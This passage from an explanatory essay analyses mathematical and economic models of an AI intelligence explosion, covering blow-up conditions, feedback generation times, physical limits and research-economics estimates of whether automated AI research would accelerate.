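| Year | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the highest value is 5 per cent above the lowest, and few measures of AI capability are precise enough to detect that difference. By year nine the highest value is about 4,000 times the lowest.

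Only the curve with $p = 1.2$ becomes infinite in finite time, and the doubling times show why. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With $p = 0.8$, the first takes 1.49 years and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. With $p = 1.2$, the first takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 10 years.

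The date of the singularity is very sensitive to $p$ when $p$ is close to 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as $(n+1)/n$ and found that the singularity comes at time $n$ if $A_0$ and $a$ are both 1. With $a = 0.5$ it comes at $2n$, so an exponent of 1.01 puts it 200 years away and an exponent of 1.001 puts it 2,000 years away. The singularity disappears only when $p$ falls to exactly 1. Early growth is similar with or without a singularity. After ten years, capability is 169 with an exponent of 1.01 and 148 with an exponent of 1.

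With an exponent below 1, the curve reaches zero at a finite date in the past. For $p = 0.8$, that date is ten years before the start. Sandberg describes economists who ruled out both infinite knowledge at a finite future date and zero knowledge at a finite past date, and therefore accepted only $p = 1$. He rightly objects that their argument requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time.

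### The blow-up condition

Nothing guarantees that AI progress follows a power law, so Ord considers any rule of the form $dA/dt = f(A)$. At capability $A$, a small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. Adding up these times over every level from $A_0$ to infinity gives

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite, provided that $f(A)$ is positive over the whole range of integration. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. A power law meets it when $p$ is above 1.

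Among power laws, therefore, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. This is not true in general. Take the rule

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A,$$

with the natural logarithm. The growth rate as a proportion of capability is $\log A$, which rises without limit, so $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of $1/(A \log A)$ is $\log\log A$, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The blow-up condition fails, and the solution is

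$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}.$$

This is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. It grows only if the starting value is above 1. Since $\log 1 = 0$, a system that starts at 1 stays there.

Starting from $A = 2$, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and the $m$th takes roughly $1/m$. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ eventually passes any number. Growth is still very fast, with a million doublings in under 14 units of time.

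A small change to this rule can produce a singularity. Moravec used $A(1 + \log A)$, which avoids the stall at 1, and found that squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back. If the original expression is instead multiplied by a similar factor containing the logarithm of a logarithm, growth becomes triple exponential, still without a singularity. Raising that new factor to any power above 1 produces one. The pattern continues with each further logarithm.

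Ord describes one way that $A \log A$ could arise. If there are $A$ AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to $\log A$ because they learn a little from one another, their total output is proportional to $A \log A$. He accepts that the range of such rules is narrow, and that duplicated work or a shortage of new ideas could easily push growth out of it.

Singular growth can also look modest until just before it becomes infinite. If $dA/dt = e^A$ and capability $A$ starts at 0, it becomes infinite after one year. It is only 4.6 with less than four days left, and 13.8 with half a minute left.

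The blow-up condition concerns growth at every level of capability up to infinity, but data cover only a limited range. Suppose that growth follows the $p = 1.2$ rule until capability reaches 1,000, in the middle of year eight, and is proportional to capability from then on. Anyone who measured it before then would find an exponent of 1.2 and could reasonably predict a singularity at year ten that would never come. Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for a coming singularity and one below 1 is evidence against, but that neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about $f$. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date.

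### A definition in two parts

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a singularity as either of two events at some finite time $T$:

- Capability goes to infinity as $t$ approaches $T$.
- Capability approaches a finite level, but the size of its rate of change has no upper limit.

They call the first event genuine blow-up and the second a gradient singularity. Because gradient singularities count, a score with a maximum, such as the average score in the parity condition, can also have a singularity. For example, a score of $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$, with $t$ in years, rises from 0 to 1 over one year. It reaches 0.5 after nine months and 0.9 with less than four days left, and its slope becomes infinite as it reaches 1.

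But an infinite slope need not have any consequences. The curve $1 + \sqrt[3]{t-1}$ is 0 at year 0, 1 at year 1 and 2 at year 2. It is vertical at year 1 and then keeps rising, more slowly. The definition also doesn't specify the direction of change, so a system whose ability fell infinitely fast would count as a singularity.

This weakness matters because of how Jafari and colleagues propose to measure capability. They use the ratio of a system's errors on a set of benchmarks to the lowest errors possible, and capability rises as this ratio falls. Capability reaches a finite maximum when the errors are as low as possible. Genuine blow-up is therefore impossible on this scale, and only a gradient singularity could occur.

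Their conditions for and against blow-up are more useful than the definition, because they need only a bound on the rate of growth and not an exact formula. If capability has passed some threshold, and above it

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \ge aA^p \quad \text{with } p > 1,$$

then $A$ becomes infinite no later than the blow-up time for the power law. To see why, imagine a second system that starts at the same level and follows the power law exactly. The real system grows at least as fast at every level, so it never falls behind.

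Jafari and colleagues try to extend this result to systems that start below the threshold. The extension fails because the condition doesn't constrain growth there, so a system could stall forever. Their bound for this case is a negative length of time.

In the other direction, suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \le a(t)\,\varphi(A),$$

where $a(t)$ reflects resources such as computing power, and $\varphi$ is a rule that fails the blow-up condition. Then $A$ stays finite, as long as $a(t)$ stays within some limit over any finite period. In particular, limited resources and an exponent of 1 or less rule out blow-up.

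The limit on resources is essential because, without it, capability can become infinite in finite time even when the exponent is 1. An example is $dA/dt = A/(1-t)$, starting from $A = 1$. With constant resources, growth would be exponential, but here the solution is $A = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at year 1 because the resource factor $1/(1-t)$ does. Jafari and colleagues miss this in one case study, where investment becomes infinite at a finite date. They conclude that capability stays finite if the exponent is at most 1, but under their assumptions the integral of the resource factor up to that date is infinite, so capability becomes infinite too.

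### Feedback takes time

In all these equations, a gain in capability immediately speeds up the next gain. Ord points out that real feedback is slower, because people or machines have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build its successor. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Let $A_n$ be capability after $n$ loops, and suppose that each loop adds $f(A_n)$:

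$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and capability starts at 1, the sequence is

$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 42,\ 1806,\ 3263442,\ \dots$$

The solution to the corresponding differential equation, $dA/dt = A^2$, becomes infinite after one year. If each loop takes a year and adds $A^2$, capability after a year is 2. If each loop takes a month and adds $A^2/12$, capability is about 6.9 after a year and nearly 5.9 million six months later. Shorter loops make rapid growth start sooner, but capability is still finite after any finite number of loops, because each loop adds a finite amount to a finite number. The same is true if each loop adds $e^A$ or any other finite amount.

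A singularity is impossible when each loop takes a fixed time, but the doubling time can still fall towards zero, which can be mistaken for an approaching singularity. With yearly loops, the average doubling time over successive loops is 12 months, then 7.6, 4.3 and 2.2, and it keeps falling.

One could object that laboratories make many small improvements all the time, so that capability rises smoothly and not in steps. Ord's conclusion survives this objection. He considers an equation in which the growth rate depends on capability at some earlier time:

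$$\frac{dA}{dt}(t) = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

If the delay $T$ is one year, growth during the first year depends only on capability in the year before the start, which was finite. Capability is therefore still finite at the end of the first year. Growth during the second year depends only on capability in the first, so capability is also finite at the end of the second year, and the same reasoning applies to every later year.

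### When a stepwise process has a singularity

A singularity is still possible if the generation time keeps shrinking. Let $T_n$ be the time that loop $n$ takes and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds, and assume for simplicity that no loop makes the system worse. Ord's theorem is that capability has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

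He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition and the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

To prove the theorem, suppose first that both conditions hold, and let $t_\infty$ be the total time for all the loops. Because the gains have an infinite sum, a finite number of loops is enough to pass any given level of capability. Those loops finish before $t_\infty$, since the later loops take time too. Capability therefore passes every finite level before $t_\infty$, which is the definition of a singularity.

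A singularity requires both the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many loops have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, capability can never exceed its starting value plus the finite sum of the gains, however many loops take place.

Both conditions are necessary, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, loop $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth loop, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the total time the loops take, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ years, is infinite.

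Suppose instead that loop $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. All the loops together take about 100.6 years, and the gains sum to infinity, so there is a singularity. But after 100 years, about seven months before the singularity, capability is only a little over 500. We can therefore infer very little from whether a process has a singularity about how fast it grows over any period that people would live through.

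Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the loop, since growth can be singular even if the gain from each loop gets smaller. He expects growth to usually be faster than exponential but never singular, because generation times probably can't shrink towards zero.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In Solomonoff's example, processor speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. This meets both conditions, because the times add up to four years and the gains have no finite sum. The example assumes that each new generation of machines runs twice as fast as the last. Moravec asked how far one could weaken this assumption.

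In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) lets $W$ stand for the world's knowledge and $V$ for computer speed. He first assumes that each advance in knowledge multiplies the speed, so that $V = e^W$. For instance, a better algorithm might halve the work, and a better circuit might then double the speed again. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed become infinite in finite time, even if people also contribute at a steady rate.

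He thought $V = e^W$ too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, knowledge again becomes infinite in finite time. The square could arise if each computer's speed and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

Generation times make the difference easier to see. Suppose that the first generation takes two years. If generation $n$ works $n$ times as fast as the first, the total time in years is

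$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = \infty.$$

A million generations would take less than 29 years, but there is no singularity. If generation $n$ works $n^2$ times as fast, the total is

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years.}$$

The exact threshold is slightly above $n$. According to Ord, Moravec found that generation $n$ must be more than $n \log n \log\log n \cdots$ times as fast as the first. The same product gives the threshold for differential equations.

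The two-year doubling is itself a simplification of a more detailed model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two quantities that both start at 1. One is the size of the computer science community, $c$, which includes machines that do the work of computer scientists. The other is the computing power that a dollar buys, $x$. They follow the equations

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = kc.$$

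Here $R$ is yearly spending on the machines, measured as the share of the original community that it would buy at starting prices. Solomonoff set $k = (\ln 2)/4$, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives $R(x-1) = k(c^2-1)/2$, and so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{k}{2}(c^2 - 1) + R.$$

For large $c$, this is close to a power law with an exponent of 2, so $c$ becomes infinite in finite time. In his main example, Solomonoff assumes that machines equal to the whole community cost 100 million dollars at the start and that spending is 10 million dollars a year, which makes $R = 0.1$. Then $c$ becomes infinite after about 11 years. It would take less than 5 years with ten times the spending and a little over 21 with a tenth of it. Spending can stay constant because computing gets cheaper so fast.

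Solomonoff did not expect this to happen literally. He noted that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. Even that would require very fast progress in hardware. In the model, $c$ reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinity, when computing costs about 1/8,700 of its starting price. That is 13 halvings in price, or 52 years of progress at the original rate. By then the price is halving every two weeks, which is too little time to design new chips and build a factory for them.

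### Floors on the generation time

Factories are only one reason to expect a minimum generation time. Ord lists loops of different lengths. For example, replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training run of a language model takes months, and rewriting the program around a model takes seconds. He thinks the fastest loops will soon run out of improvements if everything else stays the same, because each one changes only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research.

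This is a judgement, not part of the theorem. If rewriting software alone could keep producing gains, the slow loops would matter far less. The evidence so far fits Ord's view. Agents that rewrote their own programs around a fixed language model improved a lot, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not establish that the improvement sped up by itself.

With a minimum generation time, the growth of capability depends on how much each loop adds. Growth approaches linear if each loop adds a fixed amount, and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, capability can grow faster than any exponential, but it still doesn't become infinite in finite time.

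Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. He considers this potentially dangerous because safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match.

### Ceilings and physical bounds

Capability may also have a maximum. Sandberg gives the example of a universe with a finite number of useful facts, in which new ones get harder to find as the total rises. Knowledge $X$ then follows the logistic equation

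$$\frac{dX}{dt} = r(K - X)X,$$

where $K$ is everything there is to know. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest when $X$ is half of $K$, and close to zero as $X$ approaches $K$. Ord adds a similar braking term to faster growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A) - \frac{f(A)^2}{K}$$

While $f(A)$ is far below $K$, the second term is negligible. Growth stops when $f(A)$ reaches $K$.

Some ceilings are much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Progress might stop well below that level, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or for lack of training data in some field. It might also stop because of flaws in the AI that started the process, or because the system became too complex to improve. If so, two explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels.

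The height of the ceiling affects how far an explosion goes much more than when it happens. On the $p = 1.2$ curve from the table, capability reaches 1,000 after about 7.5 years, compared with 13.8 for the exponential. A ceiling at 1,000 would cut off most of the explosion. If the ceiling were $10^{28}$ times the starting level, capability would reach it about 13 minutes before year ten, assuming nothing slowed it down earlier.

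The ultimate physical limits are extremely high. Sandberg calculates from the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold, that a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can store at most about $10^{43}$ bits. Expanding into space does not allow exponential growth forever either, because nothing travels faster than light. The reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time, so doubling the time multiplies the available resources by no more than eight.

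Energy limits the speed of computing as well as its total amount. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A data centre that put a full gigawatt into erasing bits could therefore erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ a second. Jafari and colleagues combine this bound with limits on memory and data transfer to get a maximum processing rate, $\phi$, and then write

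$$\frac{dA}{dt} \le \Phi(A)\,\phi.$$

Here $\Phi(A)$ reflects how much progress a system of capability $A$ makes per unit of processing. A fixed power supply keeps $\phi$ below some constant, but that alone does not prevent a singularity. If $\Phi(A) = A^{1.2}$, the formula allows the same blow-up as before, because a more capable system makes better use of the same electricity, without limit. Jafari and colleagues can rule out blow-up only when $\Phi$ does not meet the blow-up condition, for example when it grows at most linearly in $A$. A separate limit on progress per unit of processing would also prevent blow-up, and growth would then be at most linear in time.

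### The phases of an explosion

In a scenario that Ord finds quite plausible, each loop improves capability by a constant factor, and there is both a minimum generation time and a maximum capability. For example, the factor might be 1.5, and a loop might take 12 months while people do all the research. Once AI begins to help, each loop would be 10 per cent shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

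| Phase | Generation time | Growth of capability |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 50 per cent a year |
| AI takes over more of it | Falls from 12 months to 1 | Faster than exponential |
| AI does all of it | 1 month | About 130-fold a year |
| Capability nears its ceiling | 1 month | Slows to nothing |

The second phase lasts 24 loops, or a little over nine years, and multiplies capability by about 17,000. If the ceiling is a billion times the level at the start of that phase, the third phase can last about two more years before capability nears the ceiling.

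Without the one-month minimum, the generation times would add up to exactly ten years, and capability would become infinite at that point. With the minimum, capability at year ten is about 650,000 times its starting level. The two processes are identical for the first nine years, so nobody could use the capability data to tell them apart, even though one is less than a year from a singularity.

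## Research labour, compute and diminishing returns

Better designers raise the exponent $p$, but it falls as improvements get harder to find. We can't separate these two effects using only a few years of capability data, so several people have tried to model the research itself.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the central question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He compares this to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads to an average of $k$ new neutrons. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

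If $k$ is well below 1 for AI, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose the return on work is the natural logarithm of the amount invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to the original 1,000 and invests again, it gains 6.915, and further rounds barely change the result. If $k$ is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already grows by reinvestment. If $k$ is far above 1, there is an explosion. The argument for an explosion is that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in the equivalent of faster neurons or a larger brain, which people have never been able to do.

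In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the generation time as well as on $k$. If the generation time is fixed, a constant $k$ above 1 gives only exponential growth. Nobody has a unit of mental work in which to measure $k$. Yudkowsky admits that we understand thinking far less well than Enrico Fermi, who ran the reactor, understood uranium. He proposes that people on each side of the debate write down their return curves, so that some of them can later be proved wrong.

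Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance has a different gap, because nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. If 20 units of effort raise intelligence by 2 a year, recalcitrance is 10. If the same effort later raises intelligence by only 1 a year, recalcitrance must have risen to 20. The equation can fit any history this way, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

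### The Jones equation

Economists have such a rule. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technology in general, and Ord writes it as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols represent different kinds of diminishing returns.

The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Economists call the loss from duplicated work and poor coordination "stepping on toes". If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.

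The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances, an effect economists call "fishing out". If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time $A$ quadruples. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, restoring the old rate would take about 3.2 times as many researchers.

A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Technology has kept growing because the number of researchers has grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

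Economists who apply the equation to AI usually let $A$ stand for software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability, so if half as much is enough, $A$ has doubled. By one such measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### When AI supplies the researchers

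Suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does. Let $C$ be the computing power available for running copies of it, and let $A$ be the number of copies that each unit of computing power can run. The research workforce is then $L = CA$, and the Jones equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

With fixed computing power, this is a power law with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Better software makes the next improvement harder to find, but it also provides more researchers to look for it. The exponent is above 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

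Small differences have large effects. In the table, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and efficiency starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 50 per cent a year.

| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$ | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Efficiency after 10 years | 1,024 | 58 |
| Efficiency after 20 years | infinite | 1,024 |

Much of the literature uses a different test, which is whether $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Since $\beta$ is positive, this is the same condition. The ratio is popular because it can be estimated from history. The percentage growth rate of $A$ is $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. For that to stay constant, $L^{\lambda}$ must grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so

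$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

This ratio, $r$, is 1.2 in the first column of the table and 0.86 in the second. An $r$ of 1.2 means that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

The ratio $r$ determines whether the model has a singularity, but the timing also depends on $\lambda$, because the exponent is $1 + \lambda(1 - 1/r)$. If $\lambda$ were 0.06 and $\beta$ were 0.05, $r$ would still be 1.2, but the exponent would be 1.01, and the singularity in the table would take ten times as long to arrive.

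### Evidence on the ratio

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the ratio with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers, and so on.

Suppose that each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The first three doublings then need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress fizzles. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In the long run, $r$ is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

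For real software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers. The last row is their own rough calculation, which compares a typical 28 per cent yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms with about 7 per cent yearly growth in the computing workforce.

| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
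| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, with a plausible range for $r$ of 0.8 to 2.4. They argue that efficiency figures miss both new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double $r$. Their best guess for $r$ is about 1 to 4.

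These adjustments are judgements, and without them the evidence doesn't clearly put $r$ above 1. The image recognition estimate also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. That may not matter much, because OpenAI found that for image recognition, the compute needed for training halved every 16 months and the compute needed for running halved every 15.

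A more serious problem, which Eth and Davidson acknowledge, is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. Researchers use it for experiments, so a count of researchers leaves out part of the research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubles once, giving an $r$ of 1.4. If computing power doubles three times in the same period and the two inputs count equally, research effort doubles twice and $r$ is only 0.7.

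### Can researchers replace experiments?

After automation, the number of AI researchers could rise much faster than the computing power available for experiments. What happens then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard production function:

$$F = \left[\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

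$F$ is effective research effort, which replaces $L$ in the Jones equation. $E$ is the computing power for experiments, $L$ is the number of researchers, $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If computing power gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses about $\sigma$ per cent more of it per researcher. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

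The table shows effective research when $E$ stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weights.

| AI researchers | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, experiments are indispensable, and adding researchers can at most double the research. Efficiency keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls because ideas still get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because, in that case, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

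If $\sigma$ is above 1, effective research eventually becomes roughly proportional to the number of researchers, and the condition is $\lambda > \beta$, as before. If $\sigma$ equals 1, the condition is $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$, which is harder to meet, and a laboratory that minimises costs spends a share $1-\gamma$ of its research budget on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share is the same for research as a whole, $r$ would have to be above about 3.

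### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They compared computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 means that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

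They then measured the experimental input instead by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

The results differ because models grew so quickly. Computing power became cheaper per unit, but a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Over the same period, the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that they were replacing people with computing if the relevant price is that of a unit of computing power, but that they were unable to do without it if the relevant price is that of a full-scale experiment.

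Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the version based on raw computing power were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, but it did. The version based on large experiments has weaker data, because they took a reported figure for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and applied this ratio to every laboratory and year. That makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps to explain why the regression accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

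The assumed one-to-three ratio of experiment to training computing may be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimates of $\sigma$, but nobody knows whether the ratio was stable. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and suggest that laboratories could measure substitution directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power.

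The underlying disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson note that with more efficient software, an experiment of a given size needs less computing power, so fixed hardware can run more of them. They also note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if experiments must stay close to the largest models in size, better efficiency doesn't help, because laboratories also use it to build larger models, and the experiments have to grow with them. A fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions either, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

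### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of computing power, a constant $\lambda$ is doubtful for very large workforces. It implies that doubling the number of researchers from one billion to two billion speeds up progress by the same proportion as doubling it from one thousand to two thousand. For example, Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

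Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. At any given time, these tools limit how many researchers can do useful work. If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

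AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. The objection still weakens the historical evidence, because an $r$ above 1 in the past no longer guarantees an explosion. In his model, an $r$ below 1 still rules out an explosion if the other inputs are fixed.

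### Partial automation

AI will probably automate some research tasks well before it can do all of them. Suppose that every task is necessary and that AI does 95 per cent of them at negligible cost. Human researchers could then concentrate on the other 5 per cent, which would get 20 times as much effort, as Eth and Davidson note. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress would be about six times as fast. But it would not keep accelerating, because further gains in efficiency would not add to the human effort on the remaining tasks. As ideas got harder to find, growth would slow unless AI took over more tasks.

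The result is different if AI can partly make up for a shortage of human work. Let $s$ be the percentage by which the total research workforce, in effective terms, rises when AI efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The exponent is then

$$p = 1 + s\lambda - \beta.$$

Full automation makes $s$ equal to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the exponent exceeds 1 only if $s$ is above 0.83. If AI and human researchers are interchangeable, so that their contributions add up, $s$ is the AI's share of the total. When AI does half the work, the exponent is 0.8. As efficiency improves, AI's share approaches 100 per cent and the exponent approaches 1.1. Growth measured at the halfway stage would therefore be slower than exponential, but it would become faster than exponential once AI's share passed 83 per cent.

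Automation can also be partial because AI improves only some of the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls from 100 to about 50, so overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where results are easy to check.

### Feedback between industries

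Improvements in software might not sustain an explosion by themselves but could still contribute to one. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.5 per cent and chip research by 0.6 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.5 per cent and software research by 0.6 per cent. If only one could improve, the exponent would be 0.5, which is too low to sustain an explosion. If both improve by 1 per cent, each kind of research speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so the combined exponent is 1.1, which is high enough.

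*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any number of industries. For each pair of industries, the model has a number for how strongly progress in one speeds up research in the other. These numbers form a matrix, and growth accelerates when its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of that output pays for more research.

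In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other industries leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on feedback loops having no minimum generation time.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The chip production loop, which requires building factories, is the most likely to keep accelerating but also the slowest.

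### More researchers or better ones

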